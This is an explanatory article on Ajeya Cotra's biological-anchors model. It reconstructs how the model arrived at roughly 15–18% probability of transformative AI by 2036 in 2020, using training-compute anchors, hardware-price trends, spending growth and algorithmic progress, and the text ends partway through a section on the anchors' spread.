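# How much probability the biological-anchors model gave to transformative AI by 2036, in 2020 and in 2022

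## What is the biological-anchors model, and why is 2036 the year to look at?

The biological-anchors model forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), set it out in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She treats computation as the limiting factor. She uses quantities from biology, such as the processing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI system, and then estimates when somebody could afford it. Because nobody knows the amount precisely, the model spreads its probability over the whole century, with a midpoint around 2050. She put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15% in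 2020, and at about 35% when she revised her views in August 2022.

The idea of measuring AI against the brain predates Cotra's draft. She told Daniel Filan, host of the AI-safety podcast AXRP, that earlier writers such as Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI roughly when a computer as powerful as the brain cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Their forecasts tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks these dates were too early because a computer that could run a brain is no use without the right program. Her draft also counts the computation needed to search for that program.

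### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy's use of the term goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders. He described several ways AI could have such an impact. It might do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that transforms society on that scale, or do most of the jobs that existed in 2016 at about the cost of human labour. He also counted AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if it became powerful enough to be the main cause of the change.

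The 2020 draft describes TAI in terms of economic growth, as AI that would make the world economy double about every two and a half years instead of about every 25, as it does now. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts the same threshold at growth of roughly 20–30% a year in gross world product, about ten times the present rate. Open Philanthropy has pointed out that people who talk of AI bringing a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller.

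An AI that sped up growth enough would meet this definition, whatever it was like inside. It would not have to be conscious, and it could have large gaps in its abilities. The usual test for artificial general intelligence, by contrast, is whether a system matches humans at everything.

But no one can work out how much computation to buy from a threshold for economic growth alone, so Cotra uses a narrower target, which she calls a transformative model. This is a single trained AI system that would cause the tenfold speed-up if people ran many copies of it across the economy. She pictures something like a virtual worker that can do remote work about as well, as fast and as cheaply as a human. She thinks that would be enough to transform the economy, and perhaps slightly more than is needed.

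### How much computation would train it

Cotra measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to the later essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. For example, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is three OOMs larger than GPT-3's.

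Training is learning by trial and error. A neural network starts in a random state and makes a guess, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that store whatever it has learned, so that the next guess is a little better. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of the draft for lay readers, gives the example of speech recognition, where the network hears a recording, guesses the words, receives the right answer, and repeats this millions of times. The bill grows with the size of the network and with the length of each attempt. Cotra writes it as a product:

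Training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

Here F is the computation a model does per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to do as much processing as a human does in one second. The unit is needed because computers can run faster or slower than people. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, repeats the draft's example that people read three or four words a second, so one subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that uses a thousand times the brain's FLOP per second, but also processes 3,000 to 4,000 words in that second, does about as much computation per subjective second as a person.

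To estimate F, Cotra starts from a report on the brain by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. That gives a central estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, with a couple of OOMs of uncertainty. She then multiplies by ten because, as she told Filan, human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones. Eyes, for example, are better than cameras on resolution, compactness and manufacturing cost. This suggests a penalty of a couple of OOMs, but she takes one back because a transformative model would not need every human ability. She estimates the number of parameters, P, from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, and gets around 3 × 10¹⁴.

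The last factor, K × Pᵅ, is the number of training signals the model needs, which rises with the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience, in subjective time, needed for one useful training signal. A language model predicting the next word gets a signal almost immediately. A program learning the video game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before a win or loss provides one. Natural selection is slower still, since an animal has to live for years before its success at reproducing provides a signal. Because H multiplies the other factors, a horizon a thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times more computation. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible.

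A biological anchor is a quantity from biology used to guess how much computation all this would take. The draft has six:

- Lifetime anchor: the computation one human brain does between birth and adulthood.
- Short-horizon neural network anchor: a roughly brain-sized network that gets a training signal every few seconds or minutes.
- Medium-horizon neural network anchor: the same network, with signals hours or days apart.
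- Long-horizon neural network anchor: the same network again, with signals weeks or years apart.
- Genome anchor: a network with the brain's processing power but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- Evolution anchor: the computation done by all the nervous systems in our ancestry, back to the first neurons.

The lifetime and evolution anchors count total computation directly instead of using the formula. The lifetime anchor is at the low end of the range and makes sense only if researchers can simply write down a learning procedure as good as a baby's. The evolution anchor is at the high end and assumes that they must repeat the whole evolutionary search that produced that procedure.

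Cotra weights each anchor by her probability that it is the right guide to the minimum computation needed. She then combines the weighted anchors into the training requirements distribution, her probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. This distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

### When somebody could pay for it

In the other half of the model, Cotra projects how fast the price of computation will fall and how much the richest developer would be willing to spend on one training run. Multiplying the FLOP a dollar buys by the dollars available gives the largest run anyone could afford in a given year. She also projects how quickly better algorithms will reduce the computation needed for the same result.

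To compare the computation affordable in a later year with 2020 requirements, we can scale it up to account for better algorithms and call the result 2020-equivalent compute. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company in some future year can afford 10²⁷ FLOP, and that algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020. The company then has 10²⁸ FLOP of 2020-equivalent compute. The model's probability for that year is the share of the training requirements distribution at or below 10²⁸ FLOP. The model uses a single best guess for the affordable amount in each year, so nearly all the uncertainty in the forecast comes from the requirement.

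The model estimates the probability that enough computation is affordable. Cotra uses this as a stand-in for the arrival of TAI, but TAI could come earlier or later. Several specialised systems, or clever hand-written programming, might transform the economy before anyone can afford one giant transformative model. TAI could be delayed because, as Karnofsky notes, a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model an enormous number of attempts at the task that matters. That could prove harder than paying for the computers.

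Even a fully funded training run takes time. Filan pointed out that 10³⁰ FLOP on a machine doing 10²⁰ FLOP per second would take about 100,000 days, or close to three centuries. Cotra replied that training parallelises well: a developer with 100 million examples can often process 100,000 at once, and so needs only 1,000 sequential steps. She was less sure that this would work for the anchors that require the most compute, so she expected the delay to push back the late end of the forecast more than the early end.

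Cotra thought the balance of these errors changes over time. According to Epoch AI, she argued that the model overstates the chance of TAI in the near term, because it leaves out some bottlenecks, and understates it in the long term, because researchers will probably have found other routes to TAI by then. The model's figures for 2036 may therefore be too high.

### Where the date comes from

The year 2036 comes from a forecast Karnofsky made in May 2016, not from the model. He was explaining why Open Philanthropy planned to make risks from advanced AI a major priority, partly because TAI might not be far off. He thought confident forecasts were impossible, but he put the probability of TAI within the next 20 years, or by 2036, at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the probability at 1% or more.

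His evidence was thin by his own account. The survey he considered most useful had asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with three researchers he knew well, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and he accepted that he could not reproduce them for a sceptical reader.

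Cotra wrote her draft partly to see whether a worked-out case could support the same claim. She told Filan that the exact year was a little arbitrary. Open Philanthropy cared about whether TAI was plausible, at the level of tens of percent, within 10 to 20 years. If it was, it made sense to put more money into AI risk and to base that spending on fairly specific guesses about which institutions would build TAI and with what kinds of model. If she had found no plausible story for TAI within 30 years, she expected the organisation would have shifted towards slower projects, such as working with high-school students. The comparison with 2016 is rough, because Karnofsky's claim covered more routes to TAI than the single giant training run that Cotra modelled.

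Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, finishing about a month after GPT-3 came out. In September 2020 she posted the draft on the online forum LessWrong under the title *Draft report on AI timelines*. It was a folder of documents with spreadsheets and a Python model. She described the numbers as very much in flux and asked readers not to circulate the key graphs widely, since the conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The August 2022 revision was an essay on her personal timelines.

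### A late median can hide an early chance

People usually quote a forecast's median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is hard to tell from the median how much probability the forecast gives to the event happening by 2036.

Suppose, for example, that in 2020 a machine is known to need up to ten OOMs more computation than anyone can afford, with a 10% chance for each OOM. Suppose also that affordable computation grows by one OOM every eight years. It will have grown by five OOMs by 2060, so 2060 is the median date for having enough. It will have grown by two OOMs by 2036, so the chance of having enough by then is already 20%.

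The chance by 2036 can change while the median stays at 2060. If engineers learn that the requirement lies in the fourth, fifth, sixth or seventh OOM, with a 25% chance of each, the median is still 2060 but the chance by 2036 drops to zero. If instead the uncertainty about the requirement stays the same, but a spending boom buys four OOMs by 2036 and only one more by 2060, the median is still 2060 and the chance by 2036 is 40%.

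| By the end of | Wide requirement, steady growth | Narrow requirement, steady growth | Wide requirement, early boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 2036 | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| 2044 | 30% | 0% | 43% |
| 2052 | 40% | 25% | 47% |
| 2060 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Cotra's training requirements distribution is much closer to the wide case than to the narrow one. It is not flat, however, so the near-term probability depends on how much probability she gave to low requirements and how quickly she expected spending to grow enough to meet them. She told Filan that she trusted the median more than any other output, although Open Philanthropy was more interested in the early tail.

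## How much probability did the 2020 draft put on 2036?

Cotra put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%. Her spreadsheet gives about 18%, but that is the probability that somebody will be able to afford enough computation by then to train a transformative model. Her 15% forecast also allows for things the spreadsheet leaves out.

The 15% comes from Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), which gives the conclusions of Part 4 of the draft as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She says these were close to her overall beliefs at the time, because other ways of thinking about the question did little to change her view. She also says that her probabilities fluctuated a lot and that she might have given a meaningfully different number on another day. In an interview about the draft, she gave 12–15% by 2036, a median of 2055, and a 70–80% chance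 this century. The 15% is probably accurate to within a few points at best.

For the spreadsheet, Grilo and Holm (2022), in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, give 18% by 2036. The year-by-year output is 17.4%, and Cotra called it 20% when she was trying out different settings for Filan in May 2021. Here is how the best-guess version builds up over the century:

| By | Chance that enough computation is affordable |
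|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% |
| 2030 | 8% |
| 2032 | 11% |
| 2036 | 17–18% |
| 2050 | 46–47% |
| 2100 | 78% |

The curve crosses 50% in 2052 or 2053. According to Epoch AI, Cotra rounded this to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. The curve never gets near 100%, partly because she reserved some probability for the case where none of her anchors is enough. That share falls from 10% in 2020 to 3% by 2100.

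More than half of the roughly 18% probability by 2036 falls after 2030. The cumulative probability rises by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 2032 and 2036, and by more than two points a year from 2038 to 2045. This makes the 2036 figure sensitive to timing. Moving the whole curve five years earlier would raise it to about 27%.

### Why 15% and not 18%

The lower figure allows for bottlenecks that the spreadsheet leaves out. When Cotra looked closely at any specific plan for building a transformative model, she tended to find new problems, such as making the system reliable enough to use. Regulation, a global catastrophe or a collapse of interest in AI could also stall the research altogether.

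TAI might also come sooner, because a system that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others might transform the economy and might be cheaper to build than one with a human-like balance of abilities. But researchers have less time to find such shortcuts by 2036 than by 2080. Cotra guessed that the bottlenecks and the shortcuts roughly cancel around the median, and she expected the shortcuts to matter more in the years after it.

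Her stated figures fit this pattern. They are lower than the spreadsheet's for 2036, close to them at the median, and slightly higher for 2100, at 80% instead of 78%. But the differences are small, and some may be rounding. She later recalled that her own 2020 forecast reached 10% in about 2032, almost exactly when the spreadsheet does.

We can express the correction as a delay. The spreadsheet reaches 15% between 2034 and 2035, so a forecast of 15% by 2036 is what we would get if TAI always arrived about a year and a half after somebody could first afford the training run, and never arrived by any other route. That seems a short time to gather the data, complete the run and put the result to work across the economy. The 15% is easier to defend if the delay is longer but the chance of a quicker route partly offsets it.

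Cotra told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's because the model might be wrong. Widening a distribution around the same median normally adds probability to both early and late years, which would raise the 2036 figure above 18%. Since she lowered the figure instead, she presumably gave more weight to the bottlenecks. She thought all of these outside considerations mattered less than the uncertainty already in the model.

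### From 2% to 45%

The three points between 15% and 18% are small compared with the range Cotra was willing to entertain. In Part 4 of the draft she wrote that "a very broad range, from ~2% to ~45%, could potentially be defensible" for 2036. She also published conservative and aggressive versions of the spreadsheet alongside her best guess. Grilo and Holm put the three sets of figures together:

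| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The probability of TAI by 2036 varies far more between versions of the forecast than the median or the probability by 2100. The aggressive version brings the median forward by only ten years, but makes TAI by 2036 two and a half times as likely. From the conservative version to the aggressive one, the probability by 2100 rises by half, while the probability by 2036 rises more than twentyfold. Two people could therefore both expect TAI this century and still disagree about whether to prepare for it by 2036.

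Cotra did not construct 2% and 45% as the ends of a confidence interval. Peter Wildeford, who had re-run a version of her model, made this point in a comment on Grilo and Holm's post. He also objected to averaging the two figures to get a central estimate. The result depends heavily on which average is used. The ordinary average is 23.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 11%. Neither is Cotra's estimate, and nothing in the model is a reason to prefer one over the other.

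In the 2020 draft, Cotra's best guess supports Karnofsky's 2016 claim of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and it stays a few percentage points above 10% after her downward correction. The conservative version doesn't support that claim, but it supports his weaker one, that a thorough investigation would find at least a 1% chance. A reader could therefore accept Cotra's framework, choose cautious inputs, and still reject the 10% claim.

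Other forecasts from the period fall on both sides of Cotra's. Grilo and Holm read a survey of AI researchers as giving 25% by 2036. They also cite 8% from a report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, which sets aside the details of the technology and relies on general considerations such as how long people have worked on AI. The survey question was about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while Davidson's forecast was for programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. An AI could fall short of either standard and still speed up economic growth tenfold, so these figures are only a rough check on hers.

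### How much computation 2036 would buy

The 18% depends on an estimate of the largest training run anyone could afford in 2036. Cotra expected price, spending and algorithms to improve at a steady rate and eventually level off. She told Filan that the levelling off comes after about 2060, so we can approximate her 2036 figure by assuming steady growth.

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. She started from the cost of renting a V100, an Nvidia AI chip, at about $1 an hour, and assumed that developers got about a third of its maximum speed. She also assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years, a compromise between the slower progress of the decade before 2018 and a much longer history of faster progress.

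She also had a more detailed argument for continued progress, which *Transformative AI and Compute*, a Stanford research project, describes. She thought that over about 20 years, better transistors might give a factor of three and chips designed for deep learning a factor of six. Economies of scale, and slower progress in chip design that let manufacturers spread research costs over more years and cut prices, would add another factor of eight. Together that makes a 144-fold improvement, equivalent to doubling every 2.8 years, so her assumption of 2.5 years is slightly more optimistic. She considered the hardware forecasts the part of her model most likely to contain mistakes that an expert could already identify.

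Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The most expensive published run she knew of, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, had cost roughly $1 million, and she guessed that companies had already spent $2–8 million on unpublished runs. To reach $1 billion, spending would have to double about every six months, which she thought was in line with the recent pace and with what companies like Google could afford.

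Cotra expected slower growth after 2025. Hadshar quotes her reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's assumptions with those of participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The largest technology companies each had at least $50 billion in cash, and some had over $100 billion. Each was worth close to $1 trillion and might be able to borrow 10–50% of that for a sufficiently promising project. So by 2040 a company could perhaps spend hundreds of billions of dollars to build a transformative model. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

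Spending that grows from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 doubles about every two and a quarter years. Cotra rounded this to two years in the draft's text, but Hadshar found 2.5 years in the spreadsheet. Cotra also capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, a limit based on the cost of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The cap has little effect on the probability of transformative AI by 2036, because spending in the best-guess spreadsheet does not reach it until about 2050.

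Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for TAI every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Her main evidence was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 image classifier, with 44 times less computation. That is a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers can work directly on reducing the computation needed for a fixed benchmark, but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She assumed the slowest progress for the anchors that required the least computation, on the grounds that they have less inefficiency left to remove. She said she had spent the least time on this part of the model, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later identified it as the growth assumption that was badly wrong.

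We can now reconstruct the amount affordable in 2036, using a halving time of three years as a middle value for algorithms. From 2020 to 2036 the FLOP per dollar doubles 6.4 times, an 84-fold increase. The computation needed halves a little over five times, which makes each FLOP worth about 40 FLOP in 2020. Spending has 11 years to grow from its 2025 level, and the result depends on whether we use the doubling time in the text or the one in the spreadsheet:

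| Reconstruction for 2036 | Spending doubles every 2 years (text) | Spending doubles every 2.5 years (spreadsheet) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $45 billion | $21 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| FLOP in the run | 4 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Gain from better algorithms | 40 times | 40 times |
| 2020-equivalent compute | 1.5 × 10³¹ FLOP | 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

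Under the spending assumption in the text, the 2036 run uses more than a million times as much computation as GPT-3, before counting the gain from better algorithms.

The choice of a three-year halving time for algorithms matters more than the mismatch over spending. With $45 billion to spend, a halving time of 3.5 years gives about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP of 2020-equivalent compute, and a halving time of two years gives about 10³², roughly ten times as much. Cotra used both of these halving times, for different anchors.

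Higher spending accounts for about half of the growth up to 2036, and cheaper computation and better algorithms together account for the other half. Cotra thought it quite likely that a company would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020. At her prices, that buys 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Growing from there to 1.5 × 10³¹ takes almost seven orders of magnitude, of which higher spending supplies about 3.4, cheaper computation 1.9 and better algorithms 1.6. About half of the spending growth comes before 2025, when the budget doubles about every six months.

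We can use the spreadsheet's own probabilities to estimate how much the spending mismatch matters. With the spreadsheet's doubling time of 2.5 years, 2020-equivalent compute grows about a hundredfold, or two OOMs, between 2030 and 2036. The probability rises by about ten points over the same period, or about five points per OOM. The two reconstructions differ by a factor of two, or a third of an OOM, so choosing between them changes the probability by only about one and a half points. Since the 18% comes from the spreadsheet, 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP is the better figure to pair with it.

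According to Hadshar, Cotra's conservative forecast puts the cost of the largest run in 2025 at $300 million instead of $1 billion. That is about half an OOM less computation, so at the same rate it should lower the probability by only two or three points on its own. To get from 18% to 2%, the conservative version must also assume either that growth after 2025 is much slower or that a transformative model needs far more computation.

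## Which anchors put probability before 2036, and which put almost none there?

The largest training run anyone could afford in 2036 would use about 1.5 × 10³¹ FLOP of 2020-equivalent compute. An anchor adds to the probability of TAI by 2036 only if part of its distribution lies below that amount. Roughly half or more of the distribution lies below it for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, a smaller share for the medium-horizon and genome anchors, and very little for the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

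The medians in Cotra's draft span 13 OOMs:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Distance from 1.5 × 10³¹ FLOP | Distance using the anchor's own rate of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.2 OOMs inside reach | 3.0 OOMs inside reach |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 0.2 OOMs inside reach | 0.2 OOMs inside reach |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2.3 OOMs short | 2.3 OOMs short |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3.3 OOMs short | 2.5 OOMs short |
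| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 6.8 OOMs short | 6.0 OOMs short |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 9.8 OOMs short | 9.0 OOMs short |

The last column uses the draft's separate halving times for algorithms, which are 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor, three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and two years for the other three. The two-year halving time brings the medium-horizon anchor almost as close as the genome anchor, even though its median is ten times higher. The spreadsheet's slower spending growth would put every anchor about a third of an order of magnitude further away.

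In the model, affordable compute grows by roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so we can convert these distances into dates. The lifetime median becomes affordable in about 2028, the short-horizon median in about 2036, and the genome and medium-horizon medians in the early or mid-2040s.

### A network the size of the brain

The network in the short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors does about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. Cotra estimated how many parameters it has from the number of FLOP it does per parameter each second.

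A typical network does 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass (one run from input to output). She expected a transformative model to need 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second to keep up with people. Synapses in the brain fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and human reaction times allow 4 to 10 actions a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a network doing 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

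Cotra then estimated the amount of training data with a scaling law, a formula fitted to existing networks, in which a network with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P⁰·⁸ data points. A network with ten times as many parameters therefore needs about six times as much data. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter.

Each data point takes one effective horizon of experience. She split the plausible horizons into three bands, each covering a factor of 1,000:

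- Short: from 1 second to 17 minutes of subjective time, with a midpoint of 32 seconds.
- Medium: from 17 minutes to 12 days, with a midpoint of about 9 hours.
- Long: from 12 days to 32 years, with a midpoint of about one year.

Within each band she treated every order of magnitude as equally likely.

For the short-horizon anchor, multiplying the central values (10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, 32 seconds and 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points) gives 2 × 10³² FLOP, about 20 times the draft's median of 10³¹. The two figures differ because the draft's medians come from a simulation that varies every factor, including the exponent in the scaling law, and the median of such a simulation need not equal the product of the central values. The product is closer to the median at longer horizons. It is 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP for the medium-horizon anchor, about seven times the draft's median, and 2 × 10³⁸ for the long-horizon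 anchor, about twice the median.

Rounding makes the short-horizon median somewhat more uncertain. The midpoints of the three bands are 1,000 times apart, so we would expect about the same spacing between the medians. Cotra's rounded medians are about 3,000 times apart, while Epoch AI rounds them to 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷, which are about 300 times apart. Medians of 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ would be consistent with both sets of figures. The short-horizon requirement would then be about twice what anyone could afford in 2036, instead of slightly less than that amount.

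### Seconds, hours or years between signals

Training a brain-sized network is roughly affordable in 2036 if it can learn from signals that arrive every few seconds or minutes, but far too expensive if each signal takes a year.

Cotra first argued for long horizons. She thought a single model could transform the economy only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as people do, because otherwise it could not replace an arbitrary worker or take over the hardest parts of research. Standard training methods are far less efficient than that. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, and OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 7,000 years of the team game Dota, while professional video-game players train for a few years. GPT-3 read for the equivalent of about 3,000 years and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job.

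She doubted that researchers could write a learning procedure as good as the human one by hand. She thought they would more likely use meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model that has its own, better way of learning. Natural selection appears to have done something similar over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. If it takes that long to tell which of two similar learners is better, the effective horizon is also months or years. She called the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" that probably overestimates the computation needed.

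Cotra used the model to explain why meta-learning had achieved little by 2020. She considered a network that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does, in about an hour of play. She guessed that it would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with at least 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The scaling law then implies that training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices, which was more than anyone had spent on teaching a computer to pick up video games.

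There are several ways the horizon could be shorter:

- Human trainers can reward behaviour now because they know it will pay off later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth.
- Developers can break long reasoning into short steps, train a model on the steps, and then chain them together.
- Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI Five won games lasting about 20 minutes after training with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because it was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy was enough.
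- Some valuable work comes in short episodes anyway. A customer-service model could learn from call transcripts and ratings, and most calls last only a few minutes.

Cotra thought short-horizon training could probably automate over 5% of the economically valuable work people do, or make it much more efficient. That would be an enormous business, but it would fall well short of a tenfold rise in economic growth.

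A training run would probably mix long and short tasks, and even a few long ones can dominate the average. If 1% of the data points each take a year of subjective time, the average horizon is at least 3.7 days, which is in the medium band. The average can stay below 17 minutes only if fewer than about one data point in 30,000 takes a year. So the short-horizon anchor is right only if a model needs almost no direct practice at long tasks.

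Cotra also tried a version in which longer tasks get steadily less data. A fixed fraction of the data goes to one-second tasks, the same fraction of the remainder goes to ten-second tasks, and so on up to 32-year tasks. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Training takes about five orders of magnitude more compute in the second case, and Cotra had no good evidence about which fraction is closer to the truth. She found that people's intuitions about this explained much of their disagreement about timelines.

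*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats the version with horizons of seconds as ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and AGI has not arrived. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can learn to do tasks that take much longer than the time between its useful training signals. The anchor also describes a brain-sized network that takes about 10³¹ FLOP to train with 2020 methods, so it could still be right even if a much smaller network could do short tasks without transforming the economy.

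### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor starts with the computation a person's brain does between infancy and peak productivity, a span of about a billion seconds, or 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar.

Cotra did not think researchers would match a baby's efficiency, even if this anchor is the right one, so she raised the estimate by three OOMs. She had several reasons:

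- The models of the time already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3's training data came to about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar played for about 10,000 lifetimes.
- Training a brain is more like manufacturing something than running it. A brief comparison by Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, found that human technology tends to be 3–5 OOMs worse than nature on manufacturing cost, but only 1–3 OOMs worse on energy use.
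- Babies may start life with useful assumptions about faces, language and physics, which a model would have to acquire in some other way.

She called the choice of three orders of magnitude for the multiplier somewhat arbitrary. It gave a median of 10²⁷ FLOP, which rose to 10²⁸ once she removed most of the probability from amounts of computation that companies could already afford. She gave the multiplier a spread of about five orders of magnitude, with a long tail towards higher requirements.

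Even with this increase, the median is about a thousandth of what somebody could afford in 2036, so TAI by then is likely if the lifetime anchor is right. A bell curve with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude would put about three-quarters of the probability below the affordable amount, though this estimate is rough because the distribution has a long upper tail.

But the lifetime anchor doesn't fit well with the rest of the model. Even if a brain-sized network received a training signal every second, the formula would give well over 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra saw two ways around this but thought both were unlikely. Researchers might find that a network thousands of times smaller than the brain is enough and can learn from signals a few seconds apart. Or they might train a large network on vastly less data than existing trends suggest, within a few years of trying.

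Her other objection was economic. If the lifetime anchor were right, $30 million to $1 billion of computation would have had a good chance of producing a transformative model in 2020. Several companies could easily have paid that, so investors would have had to be badly wrong about the value of AI. She didn't think markets were always efficient, but she expected that AI would be earning much more money if it were that close to transforming the economy.

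### The genome anchor

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, which is enough to specify how to grow a brain. The genome anchor therefore allows only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, about 400,000 times fewer than the brain-sized network. Because evolution tested genomes one generation at a time, the anchor uses only long horizons, from about 1 to 32 years. Its median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Having so few parameters reduces the computation by more than four orders of magnitude relative to the long-horizon anchor.

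Cotra considered two ways the genome anchor could be right. Researchers might build a compact, genome-like network, or they might train an ordinary network that needs only about as many long-horizon data points as the genome has bytes.

She was very sceptical that anyone could build the compact network soon. Each parameter would have to do millions of operations per step, instead of the usual 1 to 100, and designing such a network would probably take detailed knowledge of how genes build a brain, or an equally good substitute. If it were easy, researchers would already have done it to save money. Standard training methods might also fail to find a good solution among such networks.

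Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* questions whether the genome's size is informative at all. The Japanese canopy plant has a genome about 50 times larger than ours, and much of the human genome has nothing to do with intelligence. Cotra acknowledged that a more careful estimate would count only the part relevant to the brain. That would lower the anchor's compute requirement. If a tenth of the genome matters, for example, the scaling law gives about a sixth as much computation, and the shortfall in 2036 shrinks from 2.3 orders of magnitude to 1.5.

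Cotra found the idea of a small core of long-horizon data more plausible, but she thought that a calculation about mice counted against it. Mice have about as much DNA as people. Suppose a model of the size in her video-game example needs only one hour-long data point for each byte of the mouse genome. The training cost is then:

10¹¹ FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × 7.5 × 10⁸ data points = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

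Cotra gives the cost as $2.25 million, although at her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar it should be $2.7 million. Many laboratories could have afforded either amount. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complex new skills within minutes. She considered this substantial evidence against the genome anchor, because a cost of $200 million would explain the failure but $2.25 million would not.

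The mouse test is weaker than this comparison suggests, because the two cost estimates use different rules for the amount of data. The $200 million figure uses the scaling law, which gives about 20 data points per parameter for a network of that size, while the mouse figure uses one data point per parameter. Applying the same scaling law to the mouse genome gives about 28 data points per parameter and a cost of around $77 million, which would make it much less surprising that nobody had done it.

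However, the genome anchor's median implies only two or three data points per parameter, which would make the mouse experiment cost about $6 million. The failure to build such a model is therefore some evidence against the anchor, but its strength depends on how much data the model would need, which the draft doesn't specify precisely.

### Why the spread matters as well as the median

In 2036, the genome and medium-horizon anchors exceed the affordable amount of compute by similar margins, 2.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude. The medium-horizon anchor still gives a higher probability of transformative AI by then, because its distribution is wider and more of it falls within the affordable amount.

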